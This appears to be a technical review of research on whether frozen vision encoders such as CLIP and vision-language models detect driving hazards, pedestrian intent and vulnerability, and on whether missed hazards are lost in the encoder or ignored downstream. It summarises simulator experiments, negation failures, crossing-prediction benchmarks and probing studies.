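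A car about to hit a barrier is usually close to one, so κ might only have been tracking distance. To check this, each moment before a contact was compared with contact-free moments at which the nearest hazard was similarly far away. Some versions also matched the hazard's direction and the time until the car would reach it. κ was still lower before contacts, by 0.13 to 0.15, or about 0.8 standard deviations of κ within an episode. The score therefore carries some information about coming contacts that the hazard's distance, direction and time to contact don't explain.

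### A racetrack in every comparison

All eight captions describe a car, and most place it on a racetrack. As a car veers off course, the track moves out of view, which could lower the score whether or not a barrier is near. If the score detected barriers, it should fall most when one is close.

The results fit the first explanation better. The score fell by only 0.34 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was in the closest third of distances (95% range from a fall of 1.07 to a rise of 0.33), but by 1.37 when it was in the farthest third (95% range from 0.96 to 1.79). The score also fell more when no hazard was within 45 degrees of straight ahead (1.80) than when one was (0.79), although the first figure comes from only eight episodes.

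Tetteh and Fleming then rewrote the safe captions and scored the same frames again. The table shows how the average similarity to each set of captions changed before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Example | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Safe, negated | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
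| Danger | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

Reversing the meaning of the safe captions made almost no difference, but removing the racecar and the track reversed the effect. Even the similarity to "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53 when it should have risen. Similarity to the two captions that mention a collision but not the track showed no clear change.

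The average of the eight caption embeddings gives their common direction. This direction does not affect the margin, because adding the same vector to every caption embedding leaves **w** unchanged. Yet in a larger set of nine policies, similarity to the common direction alone fell by 0.42 standard deviations before contact, compared with 0.58 for the margin. A score that does not contrast safety with danger thus reproduces 73% of the effect.

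The contrast between safe and danger captions still contributes to the margin's fall before contact. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the division into safe and danger gave the third-largest fall, and the average fall was only 0.11. But the two divisions that gave larger falls mixed safe captions with danger captions. Two much simpler measurements of the frames, neither of which involves an encoder, also fell before contact. In the three original policies, the margin fell by 1.10, the density of edges in the picture by 0.67 and the variance of its pixels by 0.53. There were too few data to establish that the margin outperforms either of the simpler measurements.

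The camera position matters too. Tetteh and Fleming rendered the same moments through four cameras, using ten policies. The fall was clear only from the driver's viewpoint (0.45), not from behind the car or from two positions overhead. They predicted the same pattern in two other simulated tasks, but one showed the fall in three of the four views and the other only from overhead. The hazards in that last task were discs only 2 cm high, so they made them 60 cm tall so they would be easier to see from the car. This did not clearly shift the effect to the driver's view. A developer would therefore have to retest the score for every new camera and setting.

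### Evidence from other encoders

The case against hazard detection is weaker for encoders other than ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP model. Tetteh and Fleming also asked Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, whether each caption described the frame, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. The short labels in the table are "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". Figures are changes before contact, in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% range excludes zero.

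| Model | Captions | Safe | Danger | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Eight captions | −0.53* | −0.23 | −0.85* |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Two labels | −0.18 | +0.39* | −0.69* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Eight captions | +0.14 | +0.84* | −0.71* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Eight captions | −0.59* | +0.29* | −0.52* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Two labels | −0.41* | +0.23 | −0.35* |

With ViT-L/14, similarity to the danger captions rises before contact, as it should if the score detects hazards. The rise appeared in all 200 repetitions, each of which used different contact-free moments for comparison. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference from ViT-B/32 mainly to how well each model separates the captions. In ViT-B/32, a safe caption is on average as similar to a danger caption as to another safe one (0.883 in both cases), and the average safe and danger embeddings are only about 16 degrees apart. In ViT-L/14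 the angle is about 24 degrees, which makes it easier for similarity to the safe captions and similarity to the danger captions to change in different directions.

They ran the negated, absurd and unrelated captions only with ViT-B/32, so it is unclear whether ViT-L/14 responds to the barrier or to some other change in the picture. They did not test the encoder used in VLM-RL, which is larger than both.

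Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between near and far hazards. A rough calculation from their ranges gives a difference of 1.03 with a standard error of about 0.41. This would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two groups were independent, but the same episodes can contribute to both. All the scenes are also simulated. CLIP learned mostly from web images, so it might respond differently to a photograph of a real barrier.

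### Safer driving with a constant score

A danger score can improve driving without detecting danger. Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies in the hardest setting of MetaDrive, another driving simulator, with a reward bonus multiplied by κ. One control group received a constant κ of 0.85, and another received κ values recorded in a different episode and therefore unrelated to the current frame. The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes in which the cost of collisions and other violations exceeds four times the allowed budget.

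| κ during training | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No score or bonus | 10 | 0.281 |
| From the current frame | 10 | 0.192 |
| Constant | 15 | 0.176 |
| From another episode | 15 | 0.210 |

The constant did at least as well as the real confidence, and the gap between them could easily be chance (p = 0.71). The improvement from no score to a constant was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it was smaller than 0.133, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, so its size is uncertain.

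The constant may not have removed all visual information. An earlier description of the method, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), defines the bonus as κ multiplied by the frame's similarity to the safe captions. If the later experiment used the same formula, the frame could still have affected the bonus through that similarity. The placebo result is therefore strong evidence that the policies didn't need an informative κ, but weaker evidence that they needed nothing from the image.

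The earlier paper, from September 2026, also found uneven benefits. Adding the score cut the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% in MetaDrive's hard setting but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easy one. In the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with the score incurred no cost but earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so some of the cars may have been safer because they did less.

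Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP's scores could predict a contact on the racetrack within the next 1 to 40 steps. All 96 AUCs were below 0.5, ranging from 0.149 to 0.497, so every score tended to be lower before contact. They conclude that the scores give no advance warning. This is fair for similarity to the danger captions, which should rise before contact. But similarity to the safe captions should fall, so low values should count as the warning, which turns an AUC of 0.149 into 0.851. That figure partly reflects differences between whole episodes. After adjusting for those, the AUC for the same similarity is between 0.54 and 0.68, not much better than the 0.51 to 0.61 from counting the steps since the episode began.

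These results reverse the pair's earlier claim. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported that frozen CLIP can detect danger before a collision, and illustrated this with a single run in which the danger similarity rose first. It also reported a safety gain in MetaDrive's medium setting and none in the hard one, the opposite of the September results.

### Real roads and damaged images

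*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) applied a similar score to 2,000 real road images from BDD100K. The score is the image's highest similarity to any hazard caption minus its highest similarity to any safe caption, so a positive score indicates a hazard. The hazard captions name visible things, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road" and "a stopped vehicle blocking traffic". The four highest-scoring images showed busy, complicated scenes, and the four lowest mostly showed clear roads. This ranking is plausible, but a score for how busy a street looks would produce much the same one.

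Richards then damaged the images in seven ways, each at five levels of severity, and counted how often the verdict changed.

| Damage | Verdict changed | From hazard to safe | From safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Blocked areas | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
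| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Most kinds of damage mainly hid hazards that the score had flagged, while covering part of the image mainly caused new alarms.

Blurring a photograph does not change the street, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The images have no labels for real hazards, so we can't tell which. Verdicts that change when part of the image is blocked are more debatable, because a driver who cannot see 60% of the road arguably does face a hazard.

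Richards also measured how far each kind of damage moved the embedding. For JPEG compression, larger movements usually went with larger changes in the score (a rank correlation of 0.71), but for blocked areas the link was weak (0.27). A developer therefore can't assume a hazard score is stable just because the embedding barely moved.

### Captions that say "no"

One of Richards's safe captions is "a clear road with no obstacles". VLM-RL's example mentions "no car accidents", and one of Tetteh and Fleming's safe captions ends "without collisions". Each names the thing it is meant to exclude, which is risky because CLIP largely ignores negation. Kamath and colleagues found this with OpenCLIP, and Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025).

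In one test, a model chooses the right description of a photograph from four options, so guessing would score 25%. On one set of photographs, CLIP scored 82% when the right answer stated what was present and 3% when it stated what was absent. CLIP's embeddings of captions with and without the negation largely overlapped. A caption meant to describe a safe scene with the words "no car accidents" may therefore score high on pictures of car accidents, although nobody seems to have measured how much this distorts driving scores.

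Larger CLIP models and SigLIP did no better. Two medical models also lost 15.8 and 33.2 percentage points of accuracy when the choice was between an X-ray that shows a lung condition and one that does not.

Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the problem to the scarcity of negation in training captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions that mention absent objects. Together with multiple-choice training, this raised accuracy on one four-option test from 39.2% to 54.4%. In a search test with negated queries, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 48.0% to 54.5% with the images' original captions, and to 57.8% with captions that included negation for the same images. Negation therefore accounts for only about a third of the larger gain.

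ConCLIP, an earlier model trained specifically on negation, learned to separate negated captions from ordinary ones but gave nearly the same embedding to all negated captions, whichever object they mentioned. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved. *Not Just What's There* (2026) keeps CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a separate module for negation, because fine-tuning can overwrite what the model has already learned.

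For driving scores, a developer can often avoid the problem by writing "an empty road" instead of "a road with no obstacles". That doesn't help when the hazard is something missing, as in Alhamoud and colleagues' example of a safety inspector searching for "construction sites with no barriers". But they found the overlap between caption embeddings, so this failure, like OpenCLIP's, is in the text encoder. A linear probe trained on labelled photographs could test whether the image encoder separates sites with barriers from sites without them.

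## Do encoders carry the cues to a person's intent and vulnerability?

Many hazards depend on what a person is about to do or how easily that person could be hurt. Frozen encoders carry some cues to intent, such as whether people are facing each other. But systems tested on predicting what a pedestrian will do next usually also use motion data or have a part trained for the task, so the results don't isolate what the encoder contributes. There is less evidence on vulnerability, and most of it concerns objects such as guide canes, not how exposed someone is to harm.

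### What a still image shows of intent

Drivers use a pedestrian's gaze, posture, movement and distance from the kerb to guess whether the person will cross the road. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, built a predictor around such cues. They distinguish the intention to cross, a decision in the pedestrian's mind, from crossing itself. Someone waiting for a gap in the traffic has the intention but may stand still for another minute.

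A photograph can show gaze, posture and position if the person is large enough in the frame, but it gives only indirect evidence of movement. Suppose two people are two metres from the kerb. One is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in about 1.4 seconds, while the other has stopped. A photograph might catch the walker in mid-stride, or with their feet side by side, looking much like the person standing. A second photograph half a second later would show which one is walking, because the walker would be 70 centimetres closer to the road.

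Captions seldom teach an encoder to recognize intent, because few describe how events unfold over time. "People at a crossing" fits both a pedestrian about to step into the road and one who is waiting, so training on it does little to help an encoder link a raised heel or a glance over the shoulder with what happens next.

### Actions compared with objects

CLIP is somewhat worse at recognising actions than at recognising people and things. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested it on SVO-Probes, a benchmark with 421 verbs and more than 48,000 image–sentence pairs. Each sentence comes with a matching photograph and a second one that differs in its subject, verb or object. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored the matching photograph higher 88.8% of the time when the object differed, 86.9% when the subject did and 81.5% when the verb did. Guessing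 would get 50%. CLIP made about two thirds more errors on verbs than on objects.

This gap may not come from the image encoder, because the text embedding has to represent the verb too. The verbs also describe what someone is doing when the photograph is taken, so a model could tell standing from walking perfectly without representing whether a standing person is about to walk.

### What people are doing together

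*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared 348 image models, 8 video models and a range of language models with human judgements of 250 three-second videos. At least ten people rated each video on features such as how much the people faced each other and how much they acted jointly. The researchers fitted linear regressions on 200 of the videos to predict the average ratings from each model's internal vectors, then tested the regressions on the other 50. For image models, they averaged the vectors of seven frames per video. Language models received only sentences that online workers had written about the videos.

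The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for three models. CLIP ViT-L/14 had the highest overall average of any image model, DeiT3 the highest of any image model trained without captions, and MiniLM the highest of any language model.

| What people rated | CLIP (frames) | DeiT3 (frames) | MiniLM (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
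| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Arousal | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

CLIP's embeddings were better than the captions at predicting whether people were facing each other. An encoder can therefore carry a cue that captions seldom state, which the weaker, more realistic version of the theory allows. DeiT3, which learned from category labels, also carries this cue.

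Joint action was much harder to predict from the frames. With only 50 test videos, the 95% range for CLIP's score of 0.32 is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.55, but all of it lies below the range for facing, which is 0.64 to 0.87. The captions did better partly because their writers had already worked out what the people were doing. Garcia and colleagues had asked them to describe the people's "actions and interactions". CLIP's low score doesn't show that its embeddings lack the information, because 200 videos are few for a regression on thousands of numbers.

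Training with captions made no clear difference among the image models. Video models beat image models only at predicting communication, valence and arousal, but eight models are a small sample. Conwell and colleagues predicted arousal much better from photographs, though they too did worst on pictures of people.

In Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*, Leyla Isik, who led the study, says people would want an AI to know "which way a pedestrian is about to start walking". The study supports this concern only indirectly, because none of its ratings covered what anyone would do next.

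### Predicting who will cross the road

Driving research has tests for predicting pedestrians' intent and behaviour. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the JAAD dataset, which has 346 dashboard-camera clips from five places, and PIE, which comes from Toronto and labels the intention to cross separately from the act. A third dataset, PSI, began with 110 videos. In the usual version of the task, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, a model receives a short clip and predicts whether a particular pedestrian will start crossing one to two seconds later. The intention labels in PIE and PSI record what human viewers thought the pedestrian intended, so a model that predicts them is predicting a human judgement.

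Uziel and Bialer (2025), in *Optimizing Vision-Language Model for Road Crossing Intention Estimation*, adapted CLIP for this task in a system called ClipCross. Uziel and Bialer report that earlier CLIP-based methods performed poorly because CLIP's two encoders do not capture the difference between images of people who intend to cross and people who don't. ClipCross crops each frame around the pedestrian, computes its CLIP embedding and combines the embeddings of 15 frames that span half a second:

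$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{k=1}^{15}\rho_k\mathbf{f}_k$$

Training sets the weights $\rho_k$, 13 text embeddings to compare **x** with, and a small classifier. It apparently leaves the image encoder frozen. If later frames get positive weights and earlier frames negative ones, the weighted sum measures how the picture has changed. ClipCross can therefore detect some motion even though the encoder processes one frame at a time.

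ClipCross seems to depend mostly on people's location and current activity, judging by its 13 learned text embeddings. Training pulled these embeddings towards a list of 38 phrases, which included "about to cross the road", "checking for oncoming traffic" and "hesitating before crossing". Uziel and Bialer then checked which phrase each embedding most resembled. Six were closest to "away from the road" or "off the road". The other seven were closest to phrases about where people are, what they are facing or what they are doing, such as "sitting on a bench near the sidewalk". None was closest to a phrase about planning to cross, checking for traffic or hesitating. However, the nearest phrase is only a rough guide to what a learned embedding detects.

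A model can get many of these test cases right from the person's location. In the version of JAAD that Uziel and Bialer used, 2,100 of the 2,786 cases show people far from the road with no intention of crossing. In the other two test sets, most cases are crossings, so a model that always answered "crossing" would be right for 77% of PIE's test cases and 71% of PSI's.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions, allows for such imbalance. On PSI, Ashayer and colleagues report 0.59 for ClipCross and 0.78 for their own model, which uses structured features such as gaze, distance to the kerb and vehicle speed instead of images. But they took features such as gaze and hesitation from human annotators' written explanations of their judgements of intent, and the model's task is to predict those judgements. The result is evidence that the cues are useful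 once a person has spotted them, but a system with only a camera would first have to find them in the image.

### The encoder or the motion data?

Motion and position account for much of the accuracy in crossing prediction, and some systems need little else. *GTransPDM* (2024) reached 92% accuracy on PIE and 87% on JAAD using the pedestrian's position and skeletal pose and the car's motion. *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) first predicts the pedestrian's path and the car's speed, then uses both to predict crossing. It reported the best results at the time on the three most common datasets.

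Experiments that remove one kind of input have given conflicting results about whether visual or non-visual inputs matter more. *Temporal-contextual Event Learning for Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction* (2025) found that adding non-visual inputs improved every measure on PIE. On JAAD, *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) found that visual inputs contributed more than motion did. The datasets could explain the difference, because PIE records the car's motion in sync with the video and JAAD does not. *EfficientPIE* outperformed earlier models on both datasets without using motion, predicting crossing from a single observation. This shows that a single image contains useful cues to crossing, but the model was trained for this task, so the result doesn't show whether a frozen encoder would retain those cues.

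If a human driver brakes because someone is about to step out, a model can also learn to predict the crossing from the car's speed, without any information about the pedestrian. This may partly explain why adding vehicle speed and prompts about timing raised the accuracy of vision-language models by up to 19.8% in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025). A self-driving car could not rely on this clue, because it would have to decide for itself when to brake.

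Without training on the task, a vision-language model can miss many crossings. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, on short JAAD clips with the pedestrian marked. When the model predicted a crossing, it was right 96% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign of reliability. But its F1 score of 0.80 implies that it caught only about 69% of the people who crossed, and for a car, missed crossings matter more than false alarms.

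None of these studies uses a linear probe to test a frozen encoder for intent on matched pairs, which would be single frames of the same pedestrian at the same kerb, about to cross in one and not in the other. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a pretrained CLIP with a small trained network on top, which scored about 0.73. However, its virtual-reality videos are filmed from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, so they don't show the body language of the person whose choice the model predicts. The closest test to a direct probe is Theodoridis and colleagues' test of which way a simulated pedestrian faces.

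### Objects that signal a disability

*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on naming objects in photographs. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower for images taken by blind and low-vision people than for images from the web. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. Picture quality explains part of the gap. In one collection, poor lighting reduced accuracy by 23 points and blur by 11.

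CLIP's accuracy also depends on the object it has to recognise. Massiceti and colleagues tested it on videos filmed by 67 blind and low-vision people, comparing 55 disability objects, such as guide canes and Braille displays, with 431 everyday ones, such as keys. For each frame, CLIP had to choose among 20 objects, so guessing would score 5%. The researchers ran the test once with only the objects' names and once with five example images of each object. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

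| CLIP received | Scene | Disability objects | Everyday objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Object alone | 41.8 | 58.9 | 17.1 |
| Names | Cluttered | 25.8 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| Five example images | Object alone | 86.2 | 88.3 | 2.1 |
| Five example images | Cluttered | 54.5 | 69.1 | 14.6 |

The second method averages the image embeddings of the five examples and assigns each new image to the object with the nearest average, without using the text encoder. When the object is alone, this almost closes the gap, so the image embeddings mostly contained the information and CLIP failed to match it with the right name. In cluttered scenes, which are closer to what a car or a home robot would encounter, a gap of 14 to 15 points remained even with 40 examples.

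The method may make the encoder look better than it is. Each of the 486 objects belonged to one participant, so the example and test images of a cane show the same cane, which is easier to recognise than a stranger's. The method also depends on large-scale pretraining. The gap was nine to ten times larger for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million image–caption pairs than for those pretrained on a billion or more.

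Massiceti and colleagues also counted mentions of these objects in captions, as a percentage of all the phrases that name a physical object.

| Corpus | Disability objects | Everyday objects | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.0048% | 0.1106% | 16.8 |
| LAION-2B | 0.0026% | 0.0566% | 15.6 |
| DataComp-1B | 0.0036% | 0.0839% | 16.5 |

They calculated the ratios by dividing each count by the number of search terms, and this choice makes a large difference. They used about 15 synonyms for each group of disability objects but only two for each group of everyday objects. If many of the extra synonyms are rare, they pull down the average for disability objects. Dividing by the number of groups instead gives a ratio of about 2.2 for LAION-400M, but that understates the difference because two synonyms will miss many mentions of an everyday object. Captions probably do mention disability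 objects less often, but how much less is uncertain. Like other keyword counts, these can't distinguish objects that captions leave out from objects that rarely appear in the images.

Systems built on CLIP had similar trouble. The object detector OWL-ViT correctly found three of ten disability objects in all nine of their test images, compared with six of ten everyday objects. When asked for a guide cane, the image generator DALL-E 2 drew an ordinary walking stick. A driving system that confused the two might infer that a pedestrian walks slowly but not that they can't see the car.

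### Being vulnerable and being exposed

An encoder could recognise every child, wheelchair and guide cane and still carry little usable information about a person's exposure to danger. Exposure depends on where the person is, what is moving towards them and whether they can get out of the way. A wheelchair user on a wide pavement belongs to a vulnerable group but faces little danger from traffic, while a healthy adult lying in the road faces a great deal. Massiceti and colleagues' results bear only on object recognition, because they tested people's belongings, not photographs of the people using them.

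Driving datasets often don't even label what kind of person a pedestrian is. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Vision-Language Models to Pedestrian Behavior Prediction and Scene Understanding*, note that many describe pedestrians only as "walking", "crossing" or "standing", although children and older people may move slowly or unpredictably. They asked GPT-4V to describe the pedestrians in street images from Waymo's cars, along with anything unusual that needed the driver's attention. They then fine-tuned CLIP and other encoders to predict the 256 most frequent words and phrases in its descriptions.

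Fine-tuning improved CLIP's scores, but the comparison covered only 30 common labels, such as "bag", "dog" and "umbrella". It also measured success as agreement with GPT-4V, so it can't show whether either model would notice a frail pedestrian whom GPT-4V overlooked.

An early study, *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives* (Badian, Ophir and colleagues, 2023), used CLIP to look for suicide risk, a less visible kind of vulnerability, in 177,220 images that 841 US residents had posted on Facebook. CLIP scored each image on 24 features described in everyday language, such as "photo of sad people". A logistic regression used each user's combined scores to predict whether they were at high risk according to an established questionnaire. The regression outperformed common methods that learn their own features from images. Users at risk had posted images with more negative emotion and fewer signs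 of belonging.

These predictions use about 211 images per user, and combining that many can reveal a signal too faint to use in any one image. Suppose a feature scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher in images from at-risk users. If the images vary independently, the average of 211 images is higher by about 1.5 of its own standard deviations. The study's results could therefore occur even if a single image contained almost no usable information about risk.

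The sample also limits the result. Only 92 users were at high risk, 83% of all users were women, and the researchers excluded anyone who had posted fewer than 39 images. The questionnaire records suicidal thoughts and plans, not later attempts. The person at risk posted the images and may not appear in them, so the study doesn't test whether CLIP can identify a vulnerable person in a scene.

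## When a system misses a hazard, did the encoder lose it or did later stages ignore it?

Encoders lose some hazards and later stages ignore others, sometimes in the same model. The best evidence comes from experiments that trace one visual feature from the encoder to the answer. Most of these experiments use ordinary features, such as colour or direction, so their results apply to hazards only by analogy. They still show that a wrong answer alone is poor evidence that the encoder lost the feature.

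### From the encoder to the answer

Theodoridis and colleagues ran their probes on six vision-language models with fewer than four billion parameters, small enough to run in a car. Three of them, Qwen3-VL, Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, are general-purpose models, and the first two use SigLIP 2 encoders. DriveFusionQA is tuned for driving, and the other two are versions of VST, which is trained for spatial tasks. They also asked each model simple questions about the simulated street scenes and compared its answers with the probes' results.

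The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models at the closest distance, which was 10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for everything else. "Encoder" is a probe on the average of the encoder's final patch vectors. "Last layer" is a probe on the vector from which the language model picks its answer.

| Question | Guessing | Qwen3-VL: encoder | Last layer | Answer | InternVL3.5: encoder | Last layer | Answer |
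|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 50 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| How many pedestrians? | 20 | 74.4 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 61.3 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 50 | 73.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Which of the truck's indicators is on? | 50 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50 | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
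| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50.0 |

The truck's indicators show how misleading a single probe can be. On Qwen3-VL's averaged patch vectors, the probe did barely better than guessing, yet the model answered every question correctly. The language model gets information about the truck only through the encoder, so the encoder must have passed on the indicator's state, and averaging the vectors had destroyed it. With a separate average for each side of the image, probe accuracy on the encoder rose to roughly 86% for Qwen3-VL and 92% for Ovis2.5. Inside the language model, probe accuracy jumped from about 55% to 95% within one or two middle layers in all the models.

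InternVL3.5 had the same information in its last layer but answered only half the questions correctly, a clear case of what the researchers call cognitive failure. A developer who saw only the answers might replace the encoder, which would not help.

Direction of movement is harder to diagnose. The bicycle's direction was fairly readable at the last layer of both models, yet they still answered no better than chance. For the pedestrian, even the last-layer probes scored only a little above 50%. The researchers class this as perceptual failure, a label that covers a loss anywhere before the answer, not just in the encoder. Pedestrian direction at 5 metres was partly readable in the middle layers of the Qwen3-VL and Ovis2.5 encoders when left and right were averaged separately, but the language model never made that spatial pattern readable at its last layer. In InternVL3.5, the projector also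 lost much of the direction information.

An encoder can therefore retain some of this cue to intent at close range while the complete model behaves as if it had none.

### How distance weakens the signal

Probes on the encoder detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50. They could barely read direction at 20 metres or more, even for the bicycle. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so little time is left to react once direction becomes readable.

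Theodoridis and colleagues trace most of the drop to the encoder, since the difference between near and far images first appears there. At 30 metres, the pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, or about 0.2% of its area. A pedestrian's area in the image shrinks with the square of distance, so a person at 50 metres covers about a hundredth of the area they cover at 5.

Averaging over the whole image also weakens the probe. If a pedestrian changes only the patch vectors that cover them, averaging dilutes that change more when the pedestrian is smaller, so part of the apparent loss could come from the measurement. In Ovis2.5, the chance-corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. Those layers cannot add information about the street, so some of what the early probes missed must have been in the encoder's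 output. Accuracy was still lower at long range than at short range, and finding a small figure among thousands of patches is also difficult for the model.

### Models tuned for driving and space

The specialised models showed much the same pattern. DriveFusionQA detected every pedestrian and traffic barrel at 5 metres but identified the truck's active indicator only 50% of the time. A last-layer probe for the indicator scored 89%. For the side of the road, the model's answers were correct 63% of the time, while the probe scored 99%.

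One of the two versions of VST went through an additional stage of reinforcement learning. It identified the indicator 81% of the time, compared with 58% for the other. Last-layer probes scored 99.7% and 98.1%, so the extra training seems to have improved the use of information that was already there. Neither version could identify which way a pedestrian or a bicycle was moving.

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that tuning for spatial or driving tasks does not materially change how these models encode visual concepts. Their test supports this only loosely, because the tuned models, DriveFusionQA and VST, share an encoder and language-model design that none of the study's general-purpose models uses. The study therefore does not directly compare a model before and after tuning.

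### Do the models use what probes find?

To test for a causal link, the researchers shifted each model's internal vectors along a probe's direction, for instance from "person" to "no person", while the model described an image. In 94% to 100% of usable cases, the pedestrian disappeared from the description while the rest stayed accurate. The same method moved the pedestrian to the other side of the road in the description in 88% to 100% of cases and switched the truck's indicator in 77% to 100%. It failed for direction of movement, as expected given the weak probes.

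Steering the pedestrian count worked in 74% to 98% of cases for five models but in only 3 of 38 for DriveFusionQA, even though a probe on its last layer had counted pedestrians with 82% accuracy. DriveFusionQA was just as accurate when asked directly for the count, so it may use this information to answer direct questions but not to describe a scene. The steering test was also lenient, because the researchers tried five strengths on each image and counted a success if any of them worked.

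Without retraining, the probes transferred well to real photographs for the two easiest concepts. They detected pedestrians in 82% to 98% of 168 street images and counted them correctly in 62% to 90% of 52 images. The probes for direction and for the truck's indicators were not tested on real photographs.

Some cognitive failures may occur because the models had to answer with a single word. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens contains many near-duplicates of "two" or "none", and if several of them split the probability for the right answer, a wrong answer can score higher than any of them. A simple classifier that combined the scores of a few such tokens closed most of the gap in some cases but did not help in others.

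A feature that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's output. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) gave models two images with the same four abstract shapes in different places and asked which shape in the second image matched a marked one in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, while a probe on the vector at the answer position reached 64%. Removing or amplifying the directions the probe relied on changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Pushing the vector towards a different answer letter did change some answers, so the layer could affect the output, but the model did not use the information about the matching shape that the probe had found there.

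A hazard probe could mislead in the same way if it detected "child near stove" in a robot's language model but the robot did not act on that information.

### Models that do worse than their encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with the models built on them. They used four frozen encoders, each joined to the language model Vicuna. For most tasks, they read the answer from the encoder without training anything, by comparing the vectors of image patches or whole images. They then asked the complete model the same question in words, once with the images and once with a blank input.

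The table gives results for SigLIP and DINOv2 in per cent. In the three matching tasks, the model must choose which of four dots in one image corresponds to a dot in another.

| Task | Guessing | SigLIP: encoder | Full model | Blank input | DINOv2: encoder | Full model | Blank input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views | 25 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
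| Match the same part of similar objects | 25 | 39.1 | 30.4 | 31.5 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 24.8 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which object is closer | 50 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 61.2 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match an art style | 50 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

The full models did little better with the images than without them, and often did worse. Useful visual information still remained through most layers of the language model. Adjusting the prompt helped only slightly. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned one component at a time with the same number of trainable parameters, training the language model usually improved results most. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck on these tasks, though they note that encoders also have weaknesses.

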